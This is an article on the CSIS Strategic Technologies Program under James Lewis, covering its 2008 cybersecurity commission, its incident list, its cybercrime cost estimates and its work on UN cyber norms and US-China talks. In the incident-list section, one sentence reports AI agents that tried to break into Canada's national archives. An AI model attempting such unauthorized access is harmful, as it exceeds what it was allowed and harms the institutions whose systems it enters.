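# The CSIS Strategic Technologies Program under James Lewis

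## How the program worked under James Lewis

The Strategic Technologies Program conducts research on cybersecurity and technology policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, directed it from 2002 until January 2025. Under him, the program convened expert commissions that wrote cyber policy for incoming presidents, published data on cyber attacks and their cost, and held unofficial talks with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing. Lewis also helped draft the UN's voluntary rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. CSIS's *Strategic Technologies Program* page now lists topics including 5G networks, digital governance, surveillance and privacy.

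David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS in 1962. CSIS takes no policy positions, so each report represents only its authors' views, even though newspapers usually attribute the findings to "CSIS". The program has also changed its name. It published its best-known report in 2008 as the Technology and Public Policy Program, a name still in use in 2013. Some older work carries the name Technology Policy Program.

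### Lewis before and after CSIS

Much of Lewis's work in government concerned what technology Americans may sell abroad. CSIS (2023) credits him with drafting policy and regulations on arms exports, encryption, commercial satellite imagery and radio spectrum. He also helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and on civilian technology with military uses. His biography at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) goes further, saying that he co-drafted the Wassenaar text, directed the first substantial rewrite of the US arms export regulations, and wrote rules that loosened controls on encryption and reconnaissance satellites. It also credits him with the first comprehensive national cybersecurity strategy, without naming the document.

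On January 21, 2025, CSIS (2025) named Matt Pearl to succeed Lewis. By then the program was part of a new Economic Security and Technology Department. Pearl had been director for emerging technologies at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy, and before that had managed wireless policy at the Federal Communications Commission. Lewis stayed on as a non-resident senior adviser to CSIS and is a distinguished fellow at CEPA. Many online biographies still list him as the program's director, as does CSIS's April 2023 announcement of his appointment to its Pritzker Chair.

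### The commission of 2007–2008

In August 2007, more than a year before the 44th president was elected, CSIS set up a Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency. Intruders had already broken into networks at the State, Defense and Commerce departments and at NASA. The four cochairs were Representatives Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican; Scott Charney of Microsoft; and Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Lewis was project director. The members met formally four times, heard more than 30 briefings and split into eight working groups.

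CSIS published *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* in December 2008. The report concluded that cybersecurity had become a major national security problem, that any response had to respect privacy and civil liberties, and that only a comprehensive strategy covering both foreign and domestic policy would make the country safer.

The commission based its findings on the view that the most dangerous intruders were foreign militaries and intelligence services. Officials had expected attackers to open floodgates and crash airplanes, but the commission held that the actual loss was information, such as designs, blueprints and government data. It argued that market forces would not produce enough security against such opponents, and that the Department of Homeland Security was in no position to lead a contest with foreign spies. Members debated the department's role at length, and many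 thought that any cyber function left there was doomed.

The commission proposed that a new National Office for Cyberspace lead the government's cybersecurity work. The office would sit beside the NSC in the Executive Office of the President, with 10 to 20 people under an assistant to the president. Giving the lead to the intelligence agencies raised constitutional problems, because the work would reach into domestic networks, and giving it to the Pentagon could look like militarizing cyberspace. The NSC had the standing to coordinate strategy, but a cyber staff of adequate size would have overwhelmed it. The commission wanted the new office to have all three of what it named as the sources of power in a bureaucracy: access to the president, authority in law and control of budgets. Agencies would have needed the office's approval for their cyber budgets before sending them to the White House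 budget office. The members warned that a "czar" without such powers would end up marginal.

The rest of the 25 recommendations followed from the same diagnosis. The new office would work with existing regulators on security standards for critical infrastructure. The government's list of critical infrastructure had 18 sectors, which the commission narrowed to four: energy, finance, information technology and communications, and government services. Operators in those sectors would have to use strong proof of identity. Federal agencies would buy only secure products, and Congress would update laws written for older technology. The commission modeled its international proposals on efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, with norms, sanctions and groups of like-minded states. That approach fits the background of Lewis, who led the project and was a former export-control negotiator.

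### How much of it happened

President Barack Obama ordered a 60-day review of cyber policy soon after taking office and presented the result in a speech on May 29, 2009. In January 2011 the commission published its own review of progress, CSIS's *Cybersecurity Two Years Later* (2011). Its members grouped the 25 recommendations into ten areas rather than scoring each one, and found progress in almost all the areas but sufficient progress in none. The table matches the original recommendations, by number, with the 60-day review, the speech and the 2011 report.

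| Commission's request, 2008 | White House response, May 2009 | Commission's verdict, January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement that cyberspace is a vital national asset (1) | Obama made one | Crucial, but only a first step |
| Comprehensive national strategy, with open debate (2–3) | Promise of a new strategy | Still missing |
| Assistant to the president and National Office for Cyberspace (4–6, 8) | Cybersecurity coordinator with a new office | Less senior than proposed; seven months to fill the post |
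| Three new public-private groups (7, 9) | Plan to streamline existing partnerships | Too many overlapping bodies remain |
| Security rules for critical infrastructure (10–12) | Refusal to dictate standards to companies | No clear authority to regulate |
| Security requirements in federal purchasing (13–15) | Procurement among the ideas for action | A few early examples |
| Strong proof of identity, mandatory for critical infrastructure (16–19) | Plan for an identity strategy | Draft strategy too weak for critical uses |
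| New laws and clearer legal guidance (20–23) | Legal analysis across agencies | Bills in Congress, old statutes still in force |
| Training and research (24–25) | Promises on both | First steps, slow results |

The sharpest break in the table is over regulation. In the speech, transcribed by American Rhetoric, Obama thanked the commission by name and a few minutes later rejected one of its central proposals: "My Administration will not dictate security standards for private companies." The commission's members later admitted that they had not foreseen how hard internet advocates would fight them. They also said that some internet companies had lobbied against stronger measures while officials were drafting the review, and that cabinet agencies had little interest in a stronger White House office that would reduce their independence. These explanations come from people whose advice the government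 had only partly followed. The facts in the table are easy to check, but the verdict of "insufficient" depends on accepting the commission's goals.

The best evidence of the commission's influence is in the footnotes of the White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review* (2009). The review's introduction quotes the commission on the urgency of the problem. The paragraph that proposes a White House cyber official has three notes to outside sources. Two cite the commission's report, and the third cites congressional testimony by Charney, one of the commission's cochairs. White House officials clearly consulted the report for at least that proposal.

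The review team also held more than 40 meetings and received more than 100 papers from trade associations, civil liberties groups and others, and several of these contributors also asked for strong executive leadership. A 1998 directive had already set up a structure under White House leadership for protecting critical systems. George W. Bush's administration had begun its own Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, and the commission advised the next president to build on it. The proposed National Office for Cyberspace would have been built around the roughly 20 officials already coordinating the Bush initiative. The commission wrote that it had shared early findings with the Bush team and had seen them reflected in how the initiative developed, but much of the initiative was secret, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

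Other changes welcomed in the 2011 review had separate causes. U.S. Cyber Command, the military's new cyber headquarters, grew out of the Pentagon's reaction to a foreign intrusion into a classified network in late 2008. The commission arguably gave a new administration a ready design and some of its language when officials already wanted to act. The administration then took the parts that were easy to adopt and declined those that would have given someone power over agencies' budgets or companies' networks. Obama appointed Howard Schmidt as coordinator but, as the White House's page *Cybersecurity* shows, placed his office inside the National Security Staff rather than creating the separate office the commission had in mind.

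In 2021, Congress came closer to the original design by creating a National Cyber Director with an office established by statute. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, traces the post to a recommendation by a different body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher cochaired. Langevin served on both commissions, and the reasoning is similar. At the Foundation for Defense of Democracies event *Coaching the Cyber Team* (2025), a speaker defended the new office by arguing that oversight was a poor fit for the NSC, much as Lewis's commission had argued in 2008. But the law came twelve years after the proposal and followed a second commission's work, so the 2008 report looks more like a forerunner than a cause. The earlier concern about power has also returned, and Ma and Montgomery's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025)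 puts stronger authorities for the director's office first among its recommendations to the Trump administration and Congress.

The commission produced two narrower reports between its main ones, according to CSIS's *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency* (2013) page. The first, in August 2009, set out twenty basic security controls, and the second, in November 2010, dealt with the shortage of trained cybersecurity staff. The program later used the commission format again for a Cyber Policy Task Force, which CSIS's resources page lists as a past project.

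### The list of significant cyber incidents

In 2011 the commission wrote that public incidents had shown how exposed the country was, and it referred readers to the program's own list, *Significant Cyber Incidents*. The list is chronological, starts in 2006 and still grows every month. One entry from May 2006 is about intruders who downloaded terabytes of data from the State Department.

The criteria for including incidents in CSIS's list have changed slightly over the years. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2014) conceded that "significance is in the eye of the beholder" and covered successful attacks on government agencies, defense companies and high-tech companies, or economic crimes with losses above a million dollars. The May 2025 version, CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025), covered state actions, espionage and cyber attacks with losses above a million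 dollars. The current page, CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents*, returns to the 2014 wording but omits the word "successful".

The compilers apply the rule loosely. Entries for September 2026 include a leak of up to 59,000 email addresses from a Tokyo metro loyalty program and a breach affecting some 1,400 patients of an oncology company, neither with any stated loss. Another describes AI agents that tried to get into Canada's national archives and apparently failed. The compilers also make mistakes, such as a July 2026 entry that attributes an incident at the British AI Safety Institute to a "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The list is still a useful index of what the press and governments were reporting in a given month, and an analyst who needs examples of, say, Iranian attacks on water systems will find them quickly.

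The number of entries is not a reliable measure of how many attacks took place. The page has three entries for May 2026, eight for August and thirteen for September. Attacks may have quadrupled over the summer, but it is at least as likely that reporters, or the people who update the page, were busier. For comparison, the University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* holds 13,327 events for 2014 to 2023, or about 110 a month. The CSIS list is a small selection of the known cases, and CSIS does not claim to sample them evenly.

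The unknown cases are a bigger problem, and the compilers could not solve it however diligent they were. Victims often stay silent, and some never notice. After the intrusion into Google became public in 2010, only one other company came forward. A year later the commission wrote that more than 80 major companies had been victims, while a 2014 CSIS report gave the number of other large companies that lost intellectual property as 34. Since the same program arrived at such different figures for one of the most famous intrusions of the period, a list of public cases cannot give the rate of attacks, their trend or the share that any one country commits. It will also under-record operations that both attackers and victims prefer to keep secret, presumably including many by the United States and its allies.

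### The price of cybercrime

For its second well-known data product, the program tried to avoid this problem by estimating the total. CSIS made the estimates with McAfee, a security software company, in reports published in 2013, 2014, 2018 and 2020.

When McAfee (2013) announced the first study, it said that it had engaged CSIS to build an economic model, and reported a loss of $100 billion a year to the US economy and as many as 508,000 American jobs. The study was less definite. Quartz's *Cybercrime costs the US $20 billion each year* also gave $70 billion and $140 billion as alternatives in its headline, and reported that CSIS had tentatively suggested a wide variety of numbers and then tried to put each in context.

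The method is easiest to follow in the second report, CSIS's *Net Losses* (2014). Its authors defined the cost broadly. They counted stolen intellectual property, stolen money and business secrets, lost opportunities, spending on security, and the expense of recovery, including damage to reputation. They then collected whatever national figures they could find, for 51 countries with 80 percent of the world's income, and assumed that cybercrime takes a roughly constant share of national income, adjusted for a country's level of development. From there they extrapolated to the world in three ways:

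- Applying the loss rate of high-income countries to everyone gave $575 billion a year.
- Scaling up the total for all countries with public data gave $375 billion.
- Working region by region, with losses as a share of regional income, gave $445 billion.

The press mostly took the middle figure. The authors themselves called none of the three approaches satisfactory.

*Net Losses* put Germany's loss from cybercrime at 1.60 percent of GDP, Britain's at 0.16 percent and Japan's at 0.02 percent. For the European Union, it cited one estimate of $16 billion and another of nearly a trillion. It attributed most of the variation between countries to how thoroughly each one keeps its accounts. It concluded that the low figures were undercounts and that the true total was probably higher than its own estimate, although the same variation could just as well be a reason to doubt the high figures.

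*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains how surveys of cybercrime losses go wrong. Most respondents lose nothing and a few report very large sums. Because nobody can report a negative loss, exaggerations never cancel out. If one person in a survey of 1,000 wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, the average rises by $50, which adds $10 billion in false losses when scaled up to 200 million adults. CSIS ran no such survey for *Net Losses*, but it extrapolated a global total from national estimates by governments, consultants and security companies. Some of those estimates rest on surveys, and a single inflated one can greatly inflate the global total.

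Ross Anderson and colleagues made a different objection in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They separated what criminals take, indirect losses, and what society spends on defense, and declined to add them into one total because they behave so differently. For spam, the defense cost was hundreds of times what the spammers earned. A figure like $445 billion mixes all of these, so a reader cannot tell whether the remedy is more security spending or more arrests. *Net Losses* illustrated the gap between loss and gain with a stolen bicycle that costs its owner $500 and earns the thief $50, but it still gave a single total. It also acknowledged that intellectual property was both the most important part of the estimate and the hardest to value.

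Later reports raised the estimate, which reached almost $600 billion, or 0.8 percent of world GDP, in 2018. The size of the increase is unclear because CSIS gave its earlier estimate as $445 billion in 2014 in the summary on its *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* page, but as "almost $500 billion" in the report itself. The technology site SiliconANGLE's *McAfee* (2018) said critically that the study took "some liberties" to reach its headline. The fourth report, *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* (2020), put losses at about $945 billion and added $145 billion of security spending, although the 2014 definition had included security costs in the total. The four reports therefore make a poor time series. The job figures are even less reliable. The estimate of American jobs lost fell from as many as 508,000 in the 2013 announcement to as many as 200,000 in *Net Losses* a year later, though no one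 supposes that cybercrime had more than halved.

McAfee's sponsorship may have shaped the results, since a company that sells protection gains when its customers believe the danger is large. Such arrangements are common in this field. In its own review of cost studies, CISA (2024), the federal cyber defense agency, had to draw on figures from Kaspersky and Cisco, which sell security products, and from the insurer Hiscox. However, McAfee's earlier estimate, from 2009, had been as much as $1 trillion for a single year, and the White House had repeated it in the *Cyberspace Policy Review*. The Benton Institute's *Cybercrime and espionage costs $445 billion annually* noted that the 2014 study's estimate was well below that. The reduction, of more than half, suggests that CSIS was not simply trying to please McAfee.

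The sponsor's influence is easier to see in how the work was presented. McAfee's 2013 announcement gave a single large figure for American losses, although the study had given a range. *Net Losses* includes an appendix estimating the "total addressable market for cybersecurity", a figure more useful for selling security products than for measuring crime.

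## The UN rules for state conduct in cyberspace

While his program counted cyber attacks and estimated their cost, Lewis helped diplomats at the United Nations write rules against them. These rules, called cyber norms, are voluntary, non-binding standards for what states should and should not do with computer networks. Most of the drafting took place in Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small UN groups that study a subject in private and report only if every member agrees. Six GGEs worked on cybersecurity between 2004 and 2021. The fourth produced the 11 norms of 2015, which all UN members have since endorsed.

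### How a group of experts writes a report

The procedure, as Lewis described it in *Report of the International Security Cyber Issues Workshop Series*, starts in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. On the committee's recommendation, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to study a subject with the help of experts. The mandate in the Assembly's resolution largely serves as the expert group's work plan. Because the First Committee deals with security, the cyber groups decided that espionage, internet governance, development and digital privacy were outside their task, and left the details of crime and terrorism to other UN bodies.

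The five permanent members of the Security Council traditionally have a seat in every group. The UN's disarmament office proposes the other countries, balancing regions and considering each country's interest in the subject and how often it has served. Some governments lobby senior UN Secretariat officials for a place. The cyber groups had 15 members at first, 20 in 2014 and 25 in 2016. Each country names one expert, nearly always an official. Early groups included technical specialists, but governments came to prefer diplomats and arms-control negotiators because engineers could struggle to keep up once the bargaining became intense.

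Most groups meet for four separate weeks, six hours a day. No other government, company or organization may watch, not even the Red Cross, and the UN publishes no summaries. Lewis considers this secrecy essential to frank discussion. In *UN Norms*, a 2026 article for the Royal United Services Institute in London, he recalls a dinner in 2013 at which an American technology company invited the negotiators to speak. None of them spoke, and the dinner soon ended.

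The members choose a chair from among themselves. A consultant summarizes the discussion, prepares drafts and advises the chair. Every member must accept the entire report. If they cannot agree, the chair sends the Secretary-General a procedural note with the members' names and the meeting dates. The UN also limits the report's length, leaving only about 4,000 to 5,000 words for the main text after the summary, letters and list of experts.

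### What Lewis did

Biographies often call Lewis the "rapporteur" of these groups. The author's note to his 2011 paper *Confidence-building and international agreement in cybersecurity* uses the word, and a U.S. government official once thanked him for his service under that title. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), however, the chair thanked the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) as consultant to the group, represented by Lewis and Kerstin Vignard. The chairs' letters in the 2010 and 2013 reports credit him in the same way.

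"Consultant" describes Lewis's role more accurately, since he drafted text but had no seat or veto. Michele Markoff of the State Department held the American seat in 2010 and 2015, and five members led the discussions on the 2015 draft. Lewis probably wrote much of the language, since that was the consultant's job, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot tell his sentences from the members'. He has also written a good deal of the published history of the talks, in which he is partly describing his own work.

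### The case against a treaty

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a proposal for a binding treaty on cyber attacks and cyber weapons. The United States opposed it and few other countries supported it, as Lewis recounts in CSIS's *Sustaining Progress in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity* (2017).

Lewis set out his objections to a treaty on cyber weapons in *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict*, a June 2010 article published a month before the second group finished its report. A weapons treaty needs something that inspectors can count, but the equipment for a cyber attack is a laptop, an internet connection and a few programs. Spies and saboteurs also begin with the same steps, scouting a network, getting in and planting software, before they copy data or destroy it. A promise never to attack first might therefore require a state to give up spying on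 networks, which Lewis thought governments were unlikely to do. States can also hire criminals and deny involvement, although he considered the difficulty of tracing attacks overstated. He concluded that cyber attack is "a behavior rather than a technology" and that agreements should address the behavior.

Western governments also refused a treaty because one on Russian and Chinese terms could have legitimized censorship. Russia and China speak of "information security" and count hostile content as a threat to it.

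Lewis based his alternative on missile export controls and Cold War confidence-building measures. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrain their missile exports without a treaty and use shared intelligence to check compliance. Such norms increase the political consequences of an act because governments have agreed in advance that it is wrong. If states were held responsible for attacks launched from their territory, for example, Russia could not have blamed "patriotic hackers" for the 2007 attacks on Estonia. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, lower the risk of states misreading each other. Lewis wanted governments to tell one another how they decide to use cyber attacks and who may authorize them. Norms and growing trust might eventually make a formal agreement possible.

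These models fit cyberspace less well than Lewis first suggested, and by 2026 he was pointing out the problems himself. The missile regime's members shared a view of the danger, but UN members do not. The Cold War measures relied on advance notice, numerical ceilings and geographic limits, which do not suit operations that depend on surprise. They were also agreements between the rival blocs, made outside the UN, whereas most UN members are unlikely ever to fight in cyberspace.

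### From 94 words to 11 norms

The first Group of Governmental Experts, in 2004–2005, failed. Its members reportedly disagreed over how to describe the military use of networks and whether to cover content as well as infrastructure. Lewis blames American opposition. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, Estonia's expert in the 2019–2021 group, blames the permanent members of the Security Council collectively in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (2021). She adds that few governments cared about the subject until the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

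The 2010 report is only about 1,200 words long. Its five recommendations, which total 94 words, were to discuss norms, build confidence, exchange information on laws and strategies, help poorer countries develop their capacity, and look for common definitions. Lewis credits the South African expert with insisting on help for poorer countries. The recommendations did not restrain any state, but later groups built on most of them.

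In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace, that states have sovereignty over the network infrastructure on their territory, and that they must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. Lewis values the group's report for ending the idea of the internet as a "global commons" beyond the reach of governments. The agreement was a compromise. Just Security's *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security* explains that the United States and others got recognition of existing law, while Russia got a sentence that left room for new rules.

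The 2015 group turned these principles into 11 norms. In shortened form, states should:

1. Cooperate to make networks more stable and prevent harmful practices.
2. Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker.
3. Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts.
4. Help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use of networks.
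5. Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.
6. Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its operation, in breach of international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack.
9. Secure the supply chain and try to stop the spread of malicious tools.
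10. Encourage the reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies.
11. Not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks.

Only the third, sixth and eleventh norms are phrased as prohibitions. *The 2015 GGE Report* (Grigsby, 2015) attributes the norms on infrastructure and emergency teams to the United States. Lewis traces the second norm to Russia, which he says wanted grounds for objecting when others blamed it for an attack.

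The experts left out legal terms they disagreed on. They noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming the law of war, their source, because China and others argued that naming it would legitimize fighting in cyberspace. They also alluded to self-defense without using the term. Just Security warned at the time that these disputes would return.

### The failure of 2017 and the move to a larger forum

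CSIS and UNIDIR spent the first half of 2016 preparing for the next GGE. With Dutch and American funding, they held three workshops in Geneva and invited companies, academics and advocacy groups, which the GGEs excluded. The February workshop dealt with new norms. The April workshop dealt with international law, and participants concluded that the discussion had not advanced far enough for real progress in negotiations. Some representatives of developing countries said at that workshop that international law "does not work in our favour". In June the participants considered how to limit the spread of hacking tools and concluded that export controls would probably fail, since any definition of malicious software also covers tools that defenders need. Lewis, a former export-control negotiator, drafted the report that recorded this conclusion.

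The fifth group, now with 25 members, ended in 2017 without a report, even though its chair circulated a revised text after the last session. The April workshop had correctly identified the problem. The Cipher Brief lists three disputes: how international law applies, the right of self-defense, and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force that a victim may take to make an attacker stop. Russia and China feared that the United States would use all three to justify retaliation. Chinese officials also said privately that they did not want to commit themselves while their cyber capabilities lagged behind America's. Tiirmaa-Klaar also cites the damage that Russian interference in the 2016 US election had done to relations between the major powers. In 2015, negotiators had got past much the same disputes by using wording that each side could interpret in its own way.

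In 2018 the United States proposed another GGE, and Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiating body that any UN member could join. The General Assembly approved both. Western governments worried that the larger body would reopen old agreements, but according to Tiirmaa-Klaar, most newcomers wanted to build on the earlier reports. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and the OEWG's agreement extended support for the 11 norms to all UN members. A second OEWG continued the talks until July 2025.

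### The infrastructure norm and Ukraine's power grid

The experts, including one from Russia, agreed on the norms in June 2015. On December 23, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. That month the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the 2015 report. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

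If the American charges are right, the attack looks like a clear violation. A power grid is critical infrastructure by any reasonable definition, although Grigsby had complained that governments define the term differently, and often so broadly that in the United States even a film studio qualifies. The hackers acted deliberately, and the public lost a service. Only the norm's reference to international law leaves room for argument. Lewis told an informal Security Council meeting in 2020, in remarks CSIS published as *Cyber Stability, Conflict Prevention, and Capacity Building*, that the norm is "not a ban on cyberattacks", because states may still carry out attacks that respect principles such as necessity and proportionality. In his 2010 article he had counted electrical grids among the legitimate targets in war. To use that defense, however, Russia would have had to admit both to the attack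 and to being at war with Ukraine.

No UN body ruled on the case, and the norm does not provide for an investigation or a penalty. A year later, hackers cut power in part of Kyiv. People who believe that norms change little without verification or punishment can cite this as strong evidence.

Lewis accepts much of the criticism. In 2020 he said that adherence to the norms was mixed and that states had little incentive to change without consequences. In CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* (2022), he calls for like-minded governments to confront violators together, at senior level and at every meeting, and to follow up with penalties. He cites as a precedent the Western campaign of the 1990s to stop China selling missiles, in which officials raised the matter for years and showed intelligence, including satellite images, to the Chinese. Nobody has made a comparable effort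 over cyber attacks. He advises against responding with attacks on infrastructure and thinks that exposing leaders' corruption would hurt more.

Lewis would let governments decide who was responsible for an attack. He offers them 12 questions, such as whose interests the attack served and whether other countries have suffered something similar, and asks for enough evidence to convince political leaders rather than a court. He rejects the popular idea of an independent investigating body, arguing that major powers would not accept its findings. When he asked candidates for the role whether they would name China or the United States as responsible, they hesitated.

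This reply concedes much of the original case, because it adds the penalties that the norms lack. The missile precedent is also weaker than it was because, as Lewis notes, China has become far more powerful. He also observes that attacks on critical infrastructure are rare, but that is weak evidence that the norm works. In 2016 he could count only three or four cyber incidents in history that experts would regard as a use of force, so destructive attacks were already rare. Fear of retaliation may explain the restraint just as well.

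His argument about the long run is harder to test. In the RUSI article, he concedes that states routinely violate one another's sovereignty in cyberspace, but argues that norms create a framework for stability over time. A modest version of this claim has some support. In September 2019, 28 countries promised to work together to hold states to the agreed framework, which gave them a common standard to cite. Although the norm did not protect Ukraine's grid, it makes such an attack easier to condemn.

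### Lewis's assessment in 2026

As of 2026, Lewis still considers the 2015 agreement the high point of the UN talks. The second OEWG confirmed the 11 norms and put more weight on helping countries build their capacity, but in his view it produced little that was new. He thinks the negotiators made progress by leaving out the hardest subjects. They excluded espionage altogether and discussed offensive operations only in general terms, because no major power was willing to give them up. The norms are also dated and do not address cloud computing, big data or AI. Lewis wants states to update them, though he suggests no wording for AI.

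In the RUSI article, Lewis proposes a norm under which states would promise not to plant malware for later sabotage in each other's infrastructure during peacetime. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had prepared for such disruption in American energy, water and transport networks. Lewis admits that "peacetime" is open to interpretation and that outside verification is technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Another difficulty, as he argued in 2010, is that a company that finds foreign code in its network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. To build trust, he proposes that states exchange information on the size of their cyber forces, their military doctrine and, in general terms, their budgets. He would also turn the short-lived US–China agreement of 2015 against commercial cyber espionage into a norm for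 all UN members.

States could discuss these ideas in the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that succeeds the OEWG. It is open to all members, decides by consensus and reports to the First Committee. It is designed to have annual plenary sessions and two working groups, one on threats, norms, law and confidence-building and the other on capacity-building. In his article, Lewis reports no decisions by the Mechanism so far and leaves open how active it will be. He repeats a common worry that it will come to resemble the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, which he calls "famous for its inaction". He sees no room at present for a new UN agreement on norms and proposes that the Mechanism begin by discussing espionage and offensive operations.

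## Research and talks on China: espionage, telecoms and chips

Lewis also helped run talks prompted by espionage, which the UN groups refused to discuss. Starting in 2009, the program met with CICIR, a Beijing think tank, in a Track 1.5 dialogue, where think tanks organize the talks and government officials take part informally. The program also compiled lists of Chinese spying cases, and Lewis advised Washington on Huawei and China's chip industry.

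### The dialogue with CICIR

Harold, Libicki and Cevallos write in their 2016 RAND Corporation study, *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, that China proposed the talks to counter American complaints about cyber espionage. They count nine sessions between December 2009 and February 2015, alternating between Washington and Beijing. CICIR staffed the Chinese side, while CSIS drew its delegation from think tanks across Washington. Both brought more officials over time.

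The Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) describes a pair of crisis exercises that the two institutes ran in 2011. In Beijing in June, each side had to say what it would do if it were attacked by a sophisticated virus modeled on Stuxnet, the malware that disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. In Washington in December, each had to say how it would react if it knew that the other had launched the attack. Lewis, who had coordinated both exercises with the State Department and the Pentagon, said the first went well and the second "not so well". He said that officials "start out as observers and become participants". The Chinese side worked in much the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) says reporters were wrong to call these scenarios "war games", since the participants only talked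 through their responses, but Lewis had used the term himself.

*U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reports that participants in the June 2012 round of U.S.-China talks agreed that both countries would gain from restricting cyber weapons, but reached no agreement on espionage. The Americans wanted China to crack down on intellectual property theft, and the Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control of the internet and stop militarizing cyberspace. A crisis communication channel looked more achievable, but Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who attended, said that China faced large domestic obstacles to setting one up.

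Harold and colleagues found that after six years both sides still held most of their original positions. The Chinese participants understood why Americans objected to commercial espionage, but would not say whether it was legitimate in a world where every state spies for national security. They also distrusted American claims about who was behind an attack, partly because China was not good at tracing attacks itself. And they thought the United States was so dominant in cyberspace that it had little to complain about, given that it housed China's credit card and airline reservation systems and Chinese offices ran on Microsoft software.

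Lewis told a House subcommittee in July 2013 that, in private, Chinese officials had stopped denying cyber theft, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* reported. The RAND researchers also found that few of the Chinese experts they interviewed in May 2015 offered even a token denial.

That same month in 2013, the two governments opened an official working group on cybersecurity. China suspended the group in May 2014, after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The think tanks had paused their own dialogue while the official one got started. They resumed it in February 2015, so officials from both countries could meet while the working group was suspended.

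A tenth round followed in Beijing in January 2017. The Chinese participants doubted the American finding that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, and some thought the US had responded too late and too mildly to deter anyone. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, describes another round that November, at which the Chinese side refused to discuss military cyber operations. When the Americans asked about articles by Chinese defense analysts, the Chinese side replied that researchers should read only official documents. Segal attributes this to lingering anger over the 2014 indictments.

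The November 2017 meeting is the last with a readily available public account, and neither institute appears to have announced an end to the series. CICIR still hosted a similar dialogue with European governments in September 2019, according to HCSS's *8th Sino-European Cyber Dialogue (SECD) Takes Place in Beijing*. Lewis wrote in his 2026 article for RUSI that the leading cyber powers had held no regular security dialogues for more than a decade.

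### The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack foreign companies for trade secrets or other intellectual property to help their own firms compete, or knowingly back anyone who did. The pledge would prohibit a break-in to help a steel company but allow the same break-in for an intelligence agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) points out that neither leader explained how to distinguish the two purposes. China signed a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 endorsed the principle in November.

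The usual explanation for China's change of position is the threat of sanctions. In the weeks before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested that the White House was considering penalties for Chinese people and companies that profited from cyber theft, and CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* judged that the threat seemed to have worked. Harold and colleagues also suggest that China may have wanted to avoid sanctions. Neither credits the CSIS–CICIR dialogue. Chinese officials may have learned from the dialogue what Washington cared about most, but there is no direct evidence of this.

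Lewis now says the agreement collapsed "after a few months", when state and private Chinese hackers resumed stealing commercial secrets and the United States did not object. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the number of Chinese attacks had fallen. According to CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, FireEye added that the remaining attacks might be more sophisticated, and John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, confirmed that they were fewer but more focused.

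These claims can be reconciled because FireEye was counting attacks, while Lewis is judging whether China kept a promise about motives. Fewer intrusions can still include plenty of commercial theft. Lewis also reports that Chinese officials regarded stealing purely commercial technology as a matter of national security if it helped build the country's technology base, so they could continue and consider themselves compliant. Some of the hackers may have moved to other targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016. The fall in attacks may also have had domestic causes. After Xi took power, his wider campaign against corruption included a clampdown on military units that stole technology and passed it to companies for cash or favors.

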